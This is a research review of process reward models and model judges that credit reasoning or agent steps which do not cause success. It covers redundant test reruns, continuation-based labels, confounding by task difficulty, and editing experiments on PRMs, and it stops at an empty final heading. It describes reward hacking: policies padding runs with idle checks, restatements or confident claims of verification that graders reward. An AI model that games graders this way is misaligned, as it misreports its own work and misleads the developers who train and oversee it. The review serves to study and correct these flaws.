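# Process reward models and model judges that credit steps which do not cause success

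## How steps receive credit, and what makes credit spurious

Language models solve hard problems in steps, which may be lines of a derivation or, for an agent that uses tools, commands and edits. Developers can train such a model on the final result alone, or they can also score the separate steps. The step scores come from either a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step, or a model judge, which is a general language model prompted to grade. Both can give high scores to steps that usually accompany success but do nothing to produce it, and a model trained on those scores may learn to write more of these steps.

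Take a small job for a coding agent. A date function returns the wrong day in leap years, and the agent has to repair it. Its run has six steps:

1. It restates the goal: fix the leap-year bug without breaking other dates.
2. It opens the file that holds the function.
3. It corrects the faulty condition.
4. It runs the function's test, which passes.
5. It runs the same test again, with no change to the code in between. The test passes again.
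6. It announces that the bug is fixed and that it has thoroughly verified the fix.

The project's own tests, which the agent cannot see, then pass too. Step 3 surely deserves credit, and step 2 probably does, since the agent could hardly have made the edit without it. Step 4 is harder to judge, because it changed nothing here, where the fix was already right, but would have exposed a bad fix. Step 5 could not expose a bad fix unless the test gives different results at different times. Steps 1 and 6 read well but do not change the code.

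Step 5 is common in practice. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, examined 1,200 runs on real software issues and found agents rerunning identical tests without changing their patch in 49.67% to 83.00% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. Agents reran some tests because the output was cut off or because they had not yet worked out how to start the project's tests. Other reruns came from agents that kept reconsidering a diagnosis they already had enough evidence to settle. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) defines redundant verification as "re-establishing an already-settled fact with no new evidence". Its example is an agent that notes that all three tests pass and then sets out to verify the acceptance criteria "beyond just the existing tests". Whether that was redundant depends on what the tests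 covered, which makes such steps hard to grade.

### One reward for a whole run

The simplest training signal is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the run ends with the tests passing and 0 if it does not. It applies to the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of steps, including any tool calls and their results. The six-step run above earns 1, and so does a run of only steps 2 and 3.

Real trajectories mix good and bad steps, whether they succeed or fail. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had human annotators label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. In successful runs on a question-answering benchmark, 14.0% of the steps were incorrect or harmful. In failed runs on a function-calling benchmark, 64.3% of the steps were correct and useful. An outcome reward reinforces the bad steps in the successful runs and discourages the good steps in the failed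 ones.

Success is also a poor signal for identifying redundant steps. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 passing runs by coding agents and classed 10.7% as lucky passes, which reached a working patch through blind retries, for example, or without verification. Redundant steps appeared slightly more often in passing runs (50.7%) than in failing ones (47.6%). They attribute this to length, since the best runs are longer and more thorough than most failures. The gap is small, but it means that success alone does not teach a learner to score redundant steps lower.

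Working out which actions deserve the reward, known as the credit assignment problem, gets harder as runs get longer. A grade-school mathematics problem takes 3 to 10 reasoning steps, according to Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*. A coding agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, takes 20 to more than 100 turns and often over 100,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the run fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Zhang treats PRMs as one attempt to solve this problem.

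### What graders take in and put out

A PRM takes the problem, the earlier steps and the newest step, and outputs a number. In the usual design, which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a language model processes the whole solution in one pass, with a separator after each step. A small classifier attached to the model then produces a probability at each separator, which in their version is the probability that the solution up to that point contains an error. The number therefore rates the whole solution so far, and a good step that follows a mistake still gets a bad score.

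The meaning of a PRM's score depends on the labels used in training. Some PRMs predict whether a step is correct, while others predict value, the chance of success from that point on. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey both kinds in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, along with PRMs that write a critique before giving a score, which are closely related to model judges.

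A model judge takes in the task, a step or a whole trajectory, and often a rubric (a written list of criteria). It outputs text, and a program extracts a label or score from it. People write some rubrics and language models generate others. Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric with a missing or irrelevant criterion can produce a misleading reward even when the judge's comments are fluent. For example, a rubric might require the agent to verify its fix before finishing, and step 5 meets that criterion just as well as step 4.

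*AgentProcessBench* gives annotators more careful instructions. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Redundant restatements get 0, so step 1 of the leap-year run would receive no credit. Even with these rules and reference solutions, two trained annotators disagreed on about one in nine steps before discussing them.

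Developers use the scores in three ways. They can generate many complete attempts and keep the one with the highest score, which requires a rule for combining step scores. If the rule takes the lowest score in the attempt, an extra step can never raise the result, whereas only the closing announcement counts if the rule takes the last score. Developers can also score unfinished attempts during a search, extend the promising ones and drop the rest. Or they can train on the scores. A bad score in selection or search leads to one bad choice but doesn't change the model that writes the steps. Training does change that model (the policy), so it can learn to repeat steps that the grader wrongly rewards. Liu and colleagues report that PRMs often beat graders of whole solutions at selection, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

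### From a score to a changed policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several attempts at a task, and each attempt gets a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of better-than-average attempts more probable and those of worse ones less probable. An attempt's advantage measures how much better or worse than average it did. The update does not depend on why an attempt did well.

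Much of the work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the other attempts at the same task instead. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

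Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the leap-year bug and two pass. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the pointless second test run in step 5 with the same weight as the edit that fixed the bug. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that if all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

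Step scores can fill both gaps. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) summarizes a version of GRPO for step rewards in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from the steps that follow, so different steps get different advantages. But if step 5 is padding and scores above average, its score raises the advantage of the earlier steps as well as its own.

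Other methods add a grader's score to the outcome reward, and dividing by the standard deviation can then turn small differences in that score into large advantages. Suppose all four attempts pass, and a model judge adds 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.1, which a more confident closing sentence might be enough to produce, gives a larger advantage than passing the tests does when half the attempts fail.

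### Step credit, step effect and spurious credit

Step credit is the score a grader gives a step. Step effect is how much the chance of success changes when someone removes or replaces the step and continues the run from there. Spurious credit is step credit that comes from a feature associated with success rather than from the step's effect. A policy that learns to produce such features, raising its reward without doing the task better, is reward hacking.

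A step's credit appears in the grader's output, but measuring its effect takes an experiment. According to Zhang, a clean experiment requires restoring the exact state before the step, running the original step and a stated replacement, letting the same policy continue from each under the same conditions, and comparing the average results. The measured effect depends on the replacement. Step 5 has no effect compared with doing nothing, but its effect could well be negative compared with running the project's full test suite, which might have revealed damage elsewhere.

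The starting state matters just as much. Step 4 has no effect when the experimenter starts from this run, because the fix was already correct. But the policy also writes some wrong fixes, and averaged over all the fixes it tends to write, a first test run probably helps a good deal, provided the agent acts on a failure. A grader that credits step 4 may therefore be right that testing helps on average, even though it did nothing in this run. So a zero effect in a single run is weak evidence of spurious credit.

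In general, logs alone are not enough to determine a step's effect on success, as Zhang shows with a small counterexample. A coin toss that the log does not record determines whether the agent takes a certain step, and every recorded run succeeds. In one world, the runs with the step would have failed without it, and the other runs would have succeeded either way. In another, the runs without the step would have failed had the agent taken it, and the rest would have succeeded either way. The step raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first world and lowers it by the same amount in the second, yet the logs are identical. Zhang therefore treats PRM and judge scores as proxies until someone checks them against interventions or continuations of the run.

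### Correct steps and useful steps

Discussions of step scores often confuse three questions: whether the step is correct, whether it helps, and whether it looks like a step from a successful run. The answers for the leap-year run are roughly as follows.

| Step | Correct? | Helps? | Looks like success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the goal | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| 2. Opens the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
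| 3. Corrects the condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Runs the test | Yes | On average, though not in this run | Yes |
| 5. Runs it again | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6. Announces success | Yes | No | Yes |

The six steps differ only in the "Helps?" column. A grader that has learned to detect errors will find none, and one that has learned what good runs look like will rate all six steps as good.

Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for mathematics, where a logically correct step need not raise the probability of a correct final answer. Conversely, a mistaken step can raise the probability of success. For example, a failed command may return an error message that includes the name of the file the agent was looking for.

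Graders that predict value have the same problem. The chance of success is very high after step 5, so an accurate value model gives step 5 a very high score, even though the chance was already that high after step 3. Seeing that step 5 added nothing requires comparing the value before and after it. Jia and colleagues object to value-type labels on related grounds, because these labels reflect how later attempts turn out and can leave the actual error hard to find.

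Resemblance to successful runs is a useful cue for a grader because it is often accurate. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that successful runs balance exploration, explanation and validation, while unsuccessful ones repeat themselves without adapting. A grader that favours explanation and testing will therefore rank many ordinary runs correctly, but it becomes unreliable when a policy can produce both without the work that normally goes with them.

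Different kinds of evidence support different claims about spurious credit. Theory can show that, under stated assumptions, a given way of training graders will lead them to reward what accompanies success even if it doesn't cause it, but not how large the problem is in practice. Edits shown to a frozen grader, one that no policy is training against, can show that its score responds to a surface feature such as length or confident wording when the content stays the same. They can't show whether a policy would find and use that weakness. Interventions on the steps themselves measure the steps' effects, but they are evidence about spurious credit only when someone also records the grader's scores for the same steps. Training experiments come closest to the practical worry because they can show reward rising while real success stalls, but attributing this to the grader requires a comparison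 run without the step scores. Trials of corrections can test the diagnosis. If neutralizing a suspected feature restores performance, that feature was probably doing harm, unless the correction also changed something else.

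## Theory: why graders learn to reward what accompanies success

A PRM learns to predict its labels using any feature of the text that helps. Whether it credits useful steps or merely typical ones therefore depends heavily on how its developers labelled the training data, and most labelling methods do not measure a step's effect on the outcome.

### How developers label steps

The best-known early PRM, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), was trained on human labels. Annotators marked the steps of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, and neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress. Some early solutions got stuck in long series of neutral steps.

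The neutral mark comes close to recording that a step had no effect, though it depends on an annotator's opinion of what counts as progress. Much of that information can get lost later. Lightman and colleagues let users of the PRM count neutral steps as good, and they say that for a correct solution, the step labels and the final answer both give the same information, that every step is correct. They also stopped labelling at the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps that convention because it is unclear what makes a step correct once an earlier one is wrong.

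Annotation on this scale is expensive, so in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. They cut a solution off after a step and had a language model, the completer, finish it eight times. The soft label for the step is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions and trained their PRM on the hard labels, which fitted an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

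Reinforcement learning with the resulting grader's step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems. Training with a grader of whole solutions raised it to 81.8%. So such labels can still be useful on balance, even if they cause some spurious credit.

However, steps can easily get positive hard labels. If the completer succeeds from some point only one time in five, at least one of eight continuations will succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 0.83, and that is enough for a positive label. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with some successful continuations are wrong. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a method that needs even less computation. It copies the label of the final answer onto every step, so it has the same flaw as an outcome reward.

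Developers still use continuation labels, often in modified form. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) lists soft and hard labels as the two common choices. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also calls the method widely used, but objects to treating the share of successful continuations as the true probability of success when only a few were sampled. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines continuation labels with a model judge's verdicts, while *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for search agents, takes its step labels from a language model.

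### Value and change in value

A continuation label is assigned to the newest step, but the completer starts from the problem and everything written so far. Its success rate therefore estimates the chance of success from that point, to which the newest step may have contributed nothing.

Take a four-step solution that starts with a 0.5 chance of success. The values after the four steps are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9.

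| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Change in value | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

Only step 3 raises the chance of success. Step 4 changes nothing but still scores 0.9 because it follows step 3. Step 2 also changes nothing, but it scores only 0.5. The same useless sentence can therefore score 0.5 or 0.9, depending on whether the policy writes it before or after step 3.

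Now suppose a developer rewards the policy with the sum of the raw values. Two more idle steps at the end raise the total from 2.8 to 4.6, and every further restatement adds another 0.9. Taking the average instead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the two extra steps raise the average from 0.70 to 0.77. The sum of the changes stays at 0.4. If $V_t$ is the value after step $t$ and $V_0$ is the value at the start, everything in between cancels:

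$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

Lightman and colleagues compared solutions by multiplying each solution's step probabilities. Adding a step can never raise this product, just as it can never raise the lowest step score.

A value of 0.9 after step 4 is accurate, but it is a poor measure of how much credit the step deserves. The change in value is much closer to what a developer wants, because it compares the step with the average of what the completer would have written in its place. For an idle step, this is nearly the same as comparing it with no step at all. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward based on this principle, known as potential-based shaping.

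Noise is one obstacle to labeling every step with the change in value. Suppose the true value is 0.9 both before and after a step, and the developer samples eight continuations at each point. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a step that does nothing will often appear to help or hurt. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.03 takes 200 continuations at each point, for every step of every solution.

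The labels also depend on the completer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on them estimates how likely that completer is to reach the answer. A strong completer may repair a mistake and leave the value high, while a weak one may fail after a good step. Changes in value depend on the completer in the same way.

*GenPRM* takes an intermediate approach and divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to models that write software tests, and labels a step positive if its relative progress meets a threshold. People who checked 450 of these labels corrected only 46. But an idle step leaves the success rate unchanged, so its ratio is exactly 1, and any threshold of 1 or less labels it positive.

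Adding a separate measure of correctness does not solve this either. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that correctness and value could be unrelated, and reports that a grader that scored them separately did better than one that scored only value. But step 4 would score well on both if its content is true.

### When a feature marks the easy tasks

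A feature can predict success even if it never affects the result. Suppose a policy attempts 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. It finishes 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones with a routine check that has no effect on the outcome.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 360 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 380 of 500 (0.76) |
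| Without the check | 90 of 100 | 80 of 400 | 170 of 500 (0.34) |

The success rate is the same with and without the check among easy tasks, and also among hard tasks, but overall it is 42 percentage points higher with the check. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both whether the policy runs the check and whether the attempt succeeds. If a grader's only input is whether an attempt included the check, its best predictions of the success rate are 0.76 with the check and 0.34 without it.

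Continuation labels do not remove this problem. The completer succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, with or without the check, so each label is accurate for its task. The labels on checks still average 0.76 because most checks happen on easy tasks. Subtracting the value before the check from the value after it removes the problem, because the task's difficulty affects both values equally.

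A PRM's input includes the task as well as the steps, so it could in principle predict 0.9 for an easy task with or without the check. For this to happen, the task's difficulty would have to be predictable from the text, and the training data would need enough easy tasks without the check, and enough hard ones with it, to show that the check makes no difference.

A grader that recognizes easy tasks imperfectly will still rely on the check. Suppose it can sort tasks into easy and hard with 80% accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to the check. For a task that looks easy, its best prediction is 0.86 with the check and 0.55 without it, so the gap shrinks only from 42 points to 31. With 95% accuracy, the gap is still 11 points. Relying on the check gives the best prediction that the available information allows, so a more capable grader with the same information would rely on it too.

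Difficulty is likely to be partly hidden from the grader because it depends on the policy as well as the task, including how closely the task resembles what the policy has already learned. For a coding agent, it also depends on tests the grader may not see and on how well the software environment works. If an agent tends to run a final check when the solution came easily, the check is evidence about the difficulty of the attempt that the task description doesn't provide.

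Researchers have tried to separate these influences in real reasoning. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examines whether a solution's length and the share of it spent on review correlate with correctness at each level of human-rated difficulty. It then samples 64 attempts at each problem and tests whether choosing attempts by these measures improves accuracy. Choosing among attempts at the same problem holds its difficulty fixed, but not how well each attempt was already going, so I would be cautious about calling the result causal.

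 The paper's edits to the reasoning itself are stronger evidence, but they concern another measure, the share of steps that fail.

Confounding can also lead a grader to penalize harmless steps. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a PRM can learn from final outcomes alone which solutions contain errors at each point. One condition limits how much more often error-free beginnings may appear in failed attempts than in successful ones. Without this limit, a PRM could not distinguish an error from a harmless habit that occurred almost only in failed attempts.

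Comparing attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, should help. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic, and that comparing solutions to the same prompt controls for this difference in difficulty. Training this way with an outcome reward would not systematically push the policy in the example to run more checks, because checks don't affect success on any given task.

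A confounded grader removes this protection because it learned the association across different tasks but applies it to attempts at the same task. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a hard task, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and two include the check. If the grader scores those two at 0.76 and the others at 0.34, the attempts with the check get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training then reinforces the check, even though all four attempts were equally likely to succeed.

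### How a surface feature reaches the score

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, draw a causal diagram of how a step's length can affect its score. A developer wants the step's correctness to determine its score, but in the diagram length also affects the score directly. Lengthening a step while preserving its content can therefore raise its score. The diagram is an assumption, though Zheng and colleagues also measured higher scores for steps that they had lengthened in this way.

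They add that length and correctness may be associated even if neither causes the other, since very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. A grader would learn the shortcut because length helps predict correctness in ordinary solutions.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, place the surface feature earlier in the diagram. Stock phrases and other stylistic patterns influence how the policy writes a solution. They also influence its label, because annotators or automatic labelling methods favour them. The solution and its label therefore share a cause. This connection, which statisticians call a backdoor path, creates an association between them that is unrelated to correctness.

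Let $X$ be the solution, $Y$ its label, and $Z$ equal 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The grader learns the average label for a given solution:

$$E[Y \mid X] = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} E[Y \mid X, Z=z]\, P(Z=z \mid X)$$

If solutions with the feature almost always get a label of 1 and those without it almost always get 0, the right-hand side is close to $P(Z=1 \mid X)$, so the grader is in effect detecting the feature. This is an extreme case, and Song and colleagues assume the labelling bias that produces it. With the numbers from the confounding example, a grader that relied on the check alone would output $0.34 + 0.42\,P(Z=1 \mid X)$, which depends much less strongly on the feature.

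The confounding example also shows that a grader can learn to credit a step that doesn't cause success even when annotators aren't biased. An easy task makes the policy more likely to run the check and more likely to succeed, and success determines the label. Training on those labels then makes the check directly raise the score.

### Why model judges can have the same habits

A model judge may never have been trained on step labels. Its grading tendencies could then come from its general training text. Published solutions and accepted code changes often state the goal, explain the method, report a test and end with a firm conclusion. Abandoned attempts probably do so less often. A model trained to predict such text may associate these features with quality and rely on that association when it is prompted to grade a step.

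Graders may also learn to reward what accompanies success from human preferences. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people who can't easily check an answer may go by how convincing it sounds. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback moved models from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones. That work concerns the answers models write, so it is an inference that the same training also makes models prefer such answers when they act as judges.

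Some measurements suggest that language models struggle to tell whether a reasoning step is useful. In *PRO-Step*, the researchers' own labels agreed with the labelling model's on 84% of steps. They also compared the labelling model's labels with a frontier model's using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the models had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information". The figure for reasoning steps is uncertain because they made up only 10% of the audit. Low agreement also doesn't prove that either model favoured surface features, but such features could have influenced many of the labels.

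Judging only whether a step is correct is easier, but it ignores whether the step is useful. One measure of reasoning quality in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is the percentage of steps that a judge marks correct. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 75%, and adding four steps that restate a correct result would raise the score to 87.5%.

### When spurious credit changes a policy

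A grader's bad habits affect the policy only if training can act on them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for how common a feature becomes after an update. Let $s$ measure the feature in each output, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. For any feature that depends only on the text, the change in its average level $T$ is

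$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A feature becomes more common if outputs that contain it tend to gain probability, whether or not the feature caused the gain. The general form of this relationship is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait.

Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden quality determined the chance of reward, and the feature was only correlated with that quality. The feature became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no response had the feature, its frequency could not change.

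They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with hints, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. So did one of three runs at 50%. The equation closely matched the measured changes, but this case is less clean than the simulation because following a hint that is usually right does earn reward. The equation also accounts for changes between two existing versions of a policy but does not forecast them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another formal framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common.

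Spurious credit can change a policy in this way only if the credited feature does little to reduce the chance of success. Suppose the reward for success is 1 and a grader adds 0.1 for a routine check. Including the check raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than 10 percentage points. Restating the goal takes a few words and rarely does any harm, whereas a long detour might introduce a mistake or use up the agent's budget.

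Features that are easy to add also create near ties. For example, a solution with a confident closing sentence is about as likely to be correct as the same solution without it. Xu proves that when several actions are equally good, even a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to another. Actual training may stop well short of the optimal policy, and Xu shows that rewarding some randomness makes the policy respond more gradually. Still, a small bonus can matter a great deal when two ways of writing an answer would otherwise earn about the same reward.

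The feature must also vary between attempts at the same task. If a share $p$ of the attempts contain the check and each of these gets a bonus $b$, the covariance between the bonus and the check is $b\,p(1-p)$. This is zero if every attempt contains the check or none does, and largest when half do. The bonus therefore can't teach a policy to start running the check if it never does so, and it has no further effect once every attempt includes the check. If the bonus grows with the number of checks, however, an attempt with three can still score higher than an attempt with two, even when every attempt includes at least one.

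## Editing experiments on process reward models

A researcher who suspects that a PRM rewards length can take a solution, lengthen it without changing its content, and compare the two scores. The PRM is frozen, so any difference must come from the edit. If $R$ is the score, the result is

$$\Delta R = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})$$

A good PRM should give a $\Delta R$ near zero when only the wording changes and well below zero when the edit breaks the logic. Task difficulty, the confounder in the earlier routine-check example, can't explain the result because both versions answer the same question.

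Logic is harder to edit cleanly than wording. If an experimenter changes a number in the third step and leaves the fourth alone, the two steps contradict each other, and a PRM may react to the contradiction without having checked the third step. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this by starting from a verified chain of reasoning, inserting one error and recomputing every later step from it, so the wrong solution stays coherent. The two main editing studies did not recompute later steps, so some of their results may reflect a PRM's sensitivity to contradictions.

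### Deleting or changing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) edited both questions and solutions. They used four graders: two Skywork PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a PRM built on Llama 3.1, and a Llama-based grader trained on final outcomes. For the main comparison, a small mathematics model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the smaller Skywork PRM scored them before and after each edit. Each solution's score was the score of its last step.

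Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting the second half of the solution often changed them more, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them most. In a second comparison, Xu and colleagues edited only the questions. Deleting the question again had the smallest effect. Swapping in a different question had a moderate effect, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones had the largest, especially on grade-school problems.

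They then tested whether the edits affected which attempt was selected. They applied the same edit to several attempts at each question, the PRM scored them, and the highest-scoring attempt became the answer. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote the attempts for the first column, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter general model wrote those for the second.

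| What the PRM saw | Skywork PRM (1.5B), best of 16 | Llama PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 31.1 |
| No first half of the solution | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| No second half of the solution | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| A different question | 65.4 | 23.2 |

The first column is weak evidence. Selection adds only 2.1 points even with the full input, which leaves little room for the edits to make a difference, and gaps of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. The second column is more informative. Selection adds 8.2 points when the PRM is given the question and 6.3 when it isn't, or about three-quarters of the benefit. With the wrong question, selection does worse than no selection.

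Xu and colleagues conclude that these graders mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people had assumed. But deleting the question doesn't remove all the information in it, because a written solution usually repeats the question's numbers and conditions. A PRM can therefore often find an arithmetic slip without seeing the question. The PRM also uses the question when it is there. Its scores changed most when the numbers in the question and the solution no longer matched, which is appropriate, since the solution then answers a different problem.

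The results of deleting steps are also hard to interpret because the Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of success, and half a solution may well deserve a different estimate from a finished one. Xu and colleagues measured the absolute size of each change, which doesn't show whether the score rose or fell. Their results show that the score depends on how well the parts of the input fit together. The "causality" in their title refers to whether a solution follows from its question, and they did not measure whether any step caused the policy to succeed.

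### Rewording solutions and breaking their logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and the larger of Skywork's PRMs, on solutions edited in eight ways. GPT-4o edited the solutions, which came from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked where the reasoning goes wrong.

Four of the edits should not change the score: rephrasing, adding words, removing words, and reordering statements within a step. The other four disrupt the reasoning or the link between question and solution. They pair the solution with an unrelated question, change the numbers in the question, add an unfounded assumption to a step, or delete the question. In one example, the edit changes the distance to Jeff's work from 3 miles to 8, but the solution still uses 3.

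GPT-4o also checked that the wording edits left the mathematics unchanged and that the other edits did the intended damage. Tiwari and colleagues then inspected the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5 and dropped those with some other flaw. This is sensible, but it could make the PRMs look steadier than they are, because flawed pairs with smaller score changes would remain in the data.

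The table gives the mean change in score for each edit, with the standard deviation in brackets. A solution's score is the score of its last step for Skywork and its lowest step score for Qwen.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Added words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Removed words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
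| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unfounded assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Deleted question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Changes in wording had little effect on either PRM's scores. Adding words and removing words both lowered the average score slightly, so neither PRM showed signs of favouring longer solutions. The results for logic are less reassuring, because an unfounded assumption lowered a solution's score by only 0.15 with Skywork, compared with 0.78 with Qwen.

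Both PRMs also penalized changed numbers much more than an unrelated question, although a solution to a different problem is surely no better. Xu and colleagues found that the smaller Skywork PRM also penalized changed numbers more. Perhaps a PRM detects a 3 that should be an 8 more easily than a solution to the wrong problem.

The paper's text and its table are hard to reconcile on unrelated questions. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with scores typically dropping by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to detect it. In the table, however, Qwen's scores fall further than Skywork's. Skywork's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, and such a drop cannot have been typical. Either the text or the table must be wrong, or they describe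 different data. Unfounded assumptions present a similar problem. One caption lists them as something Qwen misses, but its scores for them fell by 0.78 on average, which means that it penalized most of them heavily. The claim that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots is therefore doubtful, but the text and the table both show that rewording has a small effect.

The edits support the claim that these PRMs ignore changes of wording, as a good PRM should, and respond inconsistently to broken logic. This is narrower than Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that PRMs work mainly as fluency detectors. GPT-4o's rewrites were presumably about as fluent as the originals, so the edits could hardly show whether fluency raises the score. Testing that would require making correct solutions clumsy or wrong ones more polished. An automated search also found token strings that sharply raised the smallest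 Skywork PRM's scores for flawed solutions, but it had little success against the two larger PRMs.

### Adding steps that are correct but useless

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes the case that matters most for spurious credit, a step that is true and contributes nothing. Experiments that reword steps or break their logic leave this case out. To build the benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4o edit correct solutions from the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues. In 758 of the 6,216 test cases, the edit added redundant steps, which a reader could delete without affecting the solution. Volunteers checked a tenth of all the cases and found that over 92% of the edits were correct.

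The PRMs did badly at telling redundant steps from the rest. People scored 80.2 on this task, while the best open PRM, ReasonEval-7B, scored 61.0. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork and Qwen PRMs scored 56.4 and 49.0. When the edits added errors worded with great confidence, Qwen scored 78.5 and people 86.1. Confident wording therefore did not stop Qwen from finding most of the errors, although it might still have somewhat raised the scores Qwen gave them. Measuring that effect would require comparing them with the same errors in plainer wording.

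A redundant step is not an error and leaves the chance of success about the same, so the poor result on redundant steps doesn't mean that the PRMs malfunctioned. But a developer who uses the score as step credit may reward steps that didn't help cause success.

Graders can also be biased against verification steps. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared the step ratings of GPT-5-mini, prompted as a judge, with human labels from the same dataset. The judge approved verification steps 11.9 percentage points less often than people did, though the comparison used ordinary steps rather than edited ones.

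### The evidence for a length bias

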